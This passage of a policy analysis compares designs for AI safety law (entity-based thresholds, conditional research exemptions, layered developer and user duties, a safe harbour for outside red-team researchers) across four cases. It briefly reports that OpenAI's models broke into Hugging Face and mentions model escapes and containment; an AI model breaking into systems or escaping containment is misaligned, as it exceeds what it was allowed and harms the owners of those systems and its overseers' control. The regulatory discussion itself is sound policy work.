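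Staffing is a more ordinary problem. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU unit that evaluates models has 36 people. CSIS figures for May imply about 18 known models above the EU's compute threshold, or about two officials per model. That count excludes new versions, internal models and any dangerous models below the threshold.

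## Could a rule combine capability and purpose?

A law can use capability, or the size of the developer, to decide who has duties, and use purpose to decide what those duties are. A team that trains a dangerous model to study deception would then have to keep the model secure, but wouldn't have to write instructions for customers. It is hard to choose the capability or size threshold and to deal with developers who stay just below it.

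Three designs for safety rules try to combine capability and purpose: rules for whole companies, research exemptions with conditions, and separate duties for developers and users. A fourth proposal, a legal safe harbour, deals with what AI companies forbid researchers to do.

### Regulating the whole company

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for entity-based rules by comparing drugs with banks. A drug stays the same after it leaves the factory, so American law can regulate drugs one at a time. A bank can make a safe product risky overnight by running its business badly, so the law also regulates the bank itself. They think a frontier AI company is more like a bank, because its models and methods keep changing.

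Some dangers also come from the company as a whole rather than from a single model. A company might have a very capable agent that knows nothing about making pathogens and a weaker model that knows a lot. Neither might be especially dangerous alone, but staff could connect them. A company might also let a foreign government steal a secret training method, and a rule about models wouldn't cover that.

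Their sample trigger of $1 billion a year counts a developer's planned spending for the current year as well as its actual spending in the last one. The rule would therefore cover a newly funded start-up that planned to spend that much, even if it hadn't trained anything yet.

Ball and Ramakrishnan don't commit themselves to particular duties, but they describe a range:

- The lightest rules would make the company disclose its riskiest activities, including high-stakes internal use of its models.
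- Stricter rules could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the most dangerous decisions.
- The strictest would resemble nuclear regulation, with a licence for each site, continuous inspections and security clearances for staff.

This approach makes Case C, where a company uses its unreleased model to build the next one, much easier to handle. The company might have to report at regular intervals on dangerous new abilities in any model it was training, storing or using. Nobody would have to decide whether the model had been released, whether a month of small changes had turned it into a new model, or whether its work counted as research.

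Later proposals combine spending with compute or revenue. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic's earlier proposal, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, mentioned a revenue figure of around $100 million.

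Small differences in these triggers matter a lot, as two hypothetical companies show. One is a start-up that spends $2 billion a year, has no revenue and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The other is an older company that earns $600 million a year from AI, spends $300 million a year on research and trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations.

| Proposal or law | Trigger for the main duties | Start-up | Older company |
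|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations, and over $500 million in yearly revenue | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Over 10^26 operations, over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | No | No |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Over $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Over 10^25 operations, and either revenue or research spending | Yes | Yes |

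The start-up escapes the FRONTIER Act's duties and California's heavier ones because both apply only to developers with enough revenue. Anthropic's version would cover it because the word "or" makes revenue only one of the ways to qualify. A Michigan bill described by CSIS tests both the developer's size and the model's cost. It would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if its developer had spent over $100 million on compute for models in the past year. A cheap model from a big laboratory would therefore be covered, but the same model from a small one would not.

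Supporters like spending tests because the tests exempt small companies. Scott Franklin, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, said in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the bill would let smaller innovators build technology instead of "navigating unnecessary federal red tape".

Spending is hard to count, though. *To help AI startups compete, use revenue-based thresholds*, by the venture capital firm a16z, points out that different companies may carry out different stages of a model's training. The firm would use revenue instead, which is simpler but would also exempt many of the start-ups it invests in.

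Another question is whether safety work should count toward the threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends leaving out activities whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society. Otherwise, a company just below the threshold would have a reason to do less safety research. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, counts spending on security and evaluation. If safety work is left out, a company could label an ordinary training run as safety research, and the dispute over what counts as research would then be about the company's accounts.

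Companies could also split their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could handle this, since banking law already has tests for companies under common control, and so few companies work at the frontier that the trick would be obvious. The FRONTIER Act also adds up affiliates' spending. But the text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary" and doesn't mention direct control. Read literally, this leaves out subsidiaries the company owns directly, presumably because of a drafting mistake.

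The most serious objection is that dangerous models won't stay expensive to develop. If the cost of a given capability fell 10-fold a year, a model as capable as one that costs $1 billion now would cost $100 million next year, and its developer could be outside the rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and admit they don't have "any very good answer" for dangerous models behind the frontier. They would still regulate the largest developers, because the newest dangers are likely to appear in those developers' models first.

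### A research exemption with conditions

Laws on chemicals and pathogens often free researchers from some rules as long as they keep dangerous material contained. An AI law could do the same, with a line based on capability. Research below the line would be exempt from everything. Above it, researchers would still be free of duties meant for products, such as making the model refuse dangerous requests, but only if they:

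- protected the weights from theft;
- controlled what the model could reach;
- told a regulator that the model existed and who was responsible for it;
- reported any theft, escape or serious accident.

The closest proposals for AI impose some of these conditions as general duties on large developers, without calling the result a research exemption. Anthropic's framework, the nearest match, would require covered developers to secure their whole development environment against outsiders and their own staff, report critical incidents within 15 days and publish a risk report every six months. The report would have to cover any internal model substantially riskier than the ones outsiders could use, which would probably include the model in Case C.

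Outside evaluators would also need good security if a developer gave them a model with its safeguards removed. This requirement is useful because an evaluation company was involved in the break-ins at both Anthropic and Meta.

Anthropic is proposing rules for itself and its competitors, so its choices deserve some suspicion. Its framework, published in June 2026, counts losing control of a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. That choice looks bad in hindsight, because the following month OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without injuring anyone, and a company following the framework probably wouldn't have had to report the break-in.

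The breach did create interest in containment rules. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add such rules to the bill and have a committee consider it in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). But by 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

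Choosing the threshold at which an exemption's conditions apply is difficult because researchers often discover a dangerous ability only by testing for it. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if such a discovery triggers legal duties, developers will have a reason not to test. A badly designed conditional exemption would create this incentive, because a laboratory could keep the exemption and avoid its conditions by never testing its model. A threshold based on training compute avoids the problem for large models, and the law could then make testing one of the conditions. However, a small model with unexpected hacking ability would still fall below the threshold.

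The law also has to specify what happens when a researcher breaks a condition. Withdrawing the exemption might achieve little, because a company whose prototype had escaped would then have to meet product requirements, such as writing a customer manual, for something it never meant to sell. Fining the company for poor containment would make more sense.

The main objection is that universities couldn't afford the conditions. A frontier company already has a security team, but a university group may have only a few doctoral students and a cluster shared with another department. A public facility could help. The draft Great American AI Act, a broader bill from which the FRONTIER Act grew, would establish in law a national pool of computing and data for researchers, and the government could add a secure section for models above the line. Researchers still couldn't post those models online for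 others to check. That is a real loss for science, but it is hard to see how they could both publish a model's weights and protect them from theft.

### Separate duties for developers and users

A layered law gives developers duties based on what their model can do, and gives those who build on or use the model duties based on what they use it for. The EU AI Act partly works this way. The developer of a general-purpose model has to document it and, if the model is among the most capable, assess and reduce systemic risks. Once the high-risk rules apply, a company that builds the model into a hiring tool will have its own duties, and an employer that uses the tool will have to assign someone to oversee it.

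The developer and the employer each deal with the part they know about. The employer can't tell how the developer trained the model, and the developer doesn't know who applied for the job. The Act also requires the developer to give the tool's maker the information the maker needs to comply.

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado wants American law to keep these layers apart. Laws on frontier models would deal with catastrophes, and laws on automated decisions, like Colorado's, would deal with harms such as discrimination. Maldonado worries that legislators will otherwise turn the frontier category into a catch-all. The category is growing anyway. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Maldonado would therefore replace the fixed compute line with a definition based on dangerous capabilities, updated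 regularly by the government.

The user layer can be expensive to comply with. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a bill Texas legislators considered in 2025. It would have required many businesses to write an impact assessment whenever AI materially affected someone's access to a job, a loan or another important service. On a literal reading, a company that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed one, because the site's algorithm chose who saw the ad.

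The main objection to this design is that real laws don't always divide neatly into two layers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* cites chatbot laws as an example. A rule about how companies offer chatbots to the public is clearly about use, but if the same law requires companies to train the chatbot differently, it also regulates development.

In the EU, which layer a duty belongs to makes little practical difference, because the same legislature wrote both layers and the duty applies either way. In the United States, it could determine whether the duty exists at all. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have overridden, for three years, state laws that specifically regulated AI development, while leaving state laws on AI use in place. Courts would have had to decide whether each law regulated development or use.

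The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem by overriding a narrower set of laws. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, states couldn't impose new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers to address catastrophic risk from frontier AI. A law to protect children from chatbots would probably survive, even if it affected training.

Layering also works best when the developer and the user are different parties, but in Case C they are the same company. If the developer's duties begin at release and the law doesn't list AI research as a regulated use, neither layer covers the work.

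### A safe harbour for outside researchers

A research exemption frees people from legal duties, but it doesn't change an AI company's own rules. Researchers who try to make a chatbot misbehave are often breaking its terms of service, even if they plan to report what they find. The company can close their accounts or threaten to sue.

*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, proposes a safe harbour, in which companies would protect outside researchers who study AI systems in good faith. The people who wrote it had organised an open letter asking for the same thing in March 2024, which over 350 researchers and advocates signed. The idea comes from software security, where many companies already promise not to take legal action against people who find and report flaws. The US Department of Justice also has safeguards for them.

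None of the seven major AI developers whose policies were reviewed in the February 2025 brief offered comprehensive protection. Some paid rewards for finding security flaws, but few firmly protected broader safety research. Companies may have changed their terms since then. Federal legislation hasn't filled the gap, and the sponsors' summaries of the FRONTIER Act and the draft Great American AI Act list no safe harbour for outside researchers. The draft would protect employees and contractors who report violations of AI law, but not a university group with an ordinary account.

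A safe harbour depends on purpose, so an attacker could claim to be a researcher. Companies can partly solve this by judging what people do instead of what they say they intend. They can check whether a researcher reported the flaw promptly, kept it private until the company had time to fix it, and left other customers' data alone. This works less well in biology, because someone who gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen still has the explanation after reporting the flaw.

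A developer's safe harbour also binds only the developer. If an outside tester's agents broke into somebody else's server, the victim could still sue and the police could still investigate. Congress could protect testers more broadly, but making the victim bear the losses from someone else's experiment would be hard to justify.

Even a generous safe harbour wouldn't give researchers a model to study. It would mainly help people who already had access but were afraid to use it for safety research. It wouldn't help the biologist in Case B, who wants to design proteins with the model, not test it.

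### How the designs handle the four cases

The table below is this reference's own analysis. It compares the first three designs with a pure use-based rule and a pure capability-based rule, using a simple version of each:

- The use-based rule covers uses such as hiring and medical diagnosis, but not AI research or security testing.
- The capability-based rule applies every duty to any model above a compute line, from the start of training, with no exemptions.
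- The entity-based rule covers companies that spend over $1 billion a year on broadly capable AI.
- The conditional exemption frees all research below the same compute line, and research above it if the researchers meet the four conditions.
- The layered rule starts the developer's duties at release and gives users duties for listed uses.

| Case | Use-based | Capability-based | Entity-based | Conditional exemption | Layered |
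|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** A student publishes a small model | No duties | No duties | No duties | Exempt | No duties |
| **B.** A biologist designs proteins with a frontier model on sale | None, unless the law lists protein design | Duties for the developer | Duties for the developer, if it spends enough | Duties for the developer, since the model is a product | Duties for the developer, and for the biologist if the law lists protein design |
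| **C.** A company uses an unreleased model to build its successor | No duties | Every duty, even those meant for products | Company-wide duties | Security, containment, notification and incident reports | None for the unreleased model |
| **D.** A company tests an unreleased model's hacking ability | No duties | Every duty, which could prevent the test | Company-wide duties | The test can go ahead under the same conditions | None for the unreleased model |

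The student in Case A has no duties under any of these designs. If an employer later used the student's model to choose staff, the use-based and layered rules would apply to the employer, but the others probably would not. The designs best at catching dangerous models therefore cannot replace ordinary rules on hiring.

In Case B, most of the designs regulate the developer and not the biologist. A legislature could add protein design to a list of regulated uses, but then every honest biologist would have to file paperwork, and someone secretly making a toxin would not file it. Rules on the developer affect both users, though they may do so through filters that also block the honest biologist.

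The rules differ most on Case C. The use-based and layered rules do not cover the work at all. The capability-based rule covers it, but treats a research model like a chatbot with millions of customers. The entity-based rule and the conditional exemption both give reasonable results for a large company, but differ in less typical cases. A start-up that spends $300 million a year on a very capable model would have to meet the exemption's conditions but would fall outside the entity-based rule. A giant company experimenting with a small model would be covered by the entity-based rule but would not have to meet the conditions.

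In Case D, a capability-based rule that always required refusals would prevent the test, while a use-based rule would let the testers run it on a badly configured network. The conditional exemption avoids both problems by allowing the dangerous experiment but regulating how it is contained.

The entity-based rule could achieve the same thing if legislators chose the right duties, but it might miss a small evaluation company that ran the test for a developer. Legislators could fix this by making the developer responsible for its contractors, or by adopting Anthropic's idea of security duties for anyone with privileged access.

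### Effects on the access gap

None of the five rules in the table requires a developer to share its best model. They affect access only indirectly, by changing what it costs to train, use or release a model.

The pure capability-based rule would probably widen the gap in the way Jeremy Howard feared, by making developers keep their weights private and sell only a limited service. The layered rule could also widen it if releasing a model brought heavy duties, because keeping the model in-house would be cheaper. There is little sign of this so far.

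A use-based rule would mostly leave the gap unchanged. An entity-based rule would too, if its duties covered internal use as well as release. A company then couldn't avoid those duties by withholding a model, and smaller laboratories could still publish theirs.

The conditional exemption would make secret internal research more expensive than a blanket exemption would, which gives a company less reason to withhold a model. But it could also shut out universities that couldn't meet the security conditions, and they are among the outsiders most likely to publish what they learn. A shared secure facility would matter more for access than exactly where the rule draws the line.

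The safe harbour would narrow the gap slightly by letting outsiders run tests that only a company's staff and chosen partners can safely run now. It wouldn't give outsiders access to unreleased models or require the company to remove its filters.

A duty to provide access would be more direct. The draft Great American AI Act, as summarised by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, would require large developers to give model access to the maintainers of critical open-source software so that they could improve its security. This resembles the trusted-access schemes that companies already run, except that the law would decide who qualified. The summary mentions only "AI model access", so a developer might be able to comply by offering the public version with its hacking filters still on. The summary of the FRONTIER Act, the narrower bill that followed, doesn't include the duty.
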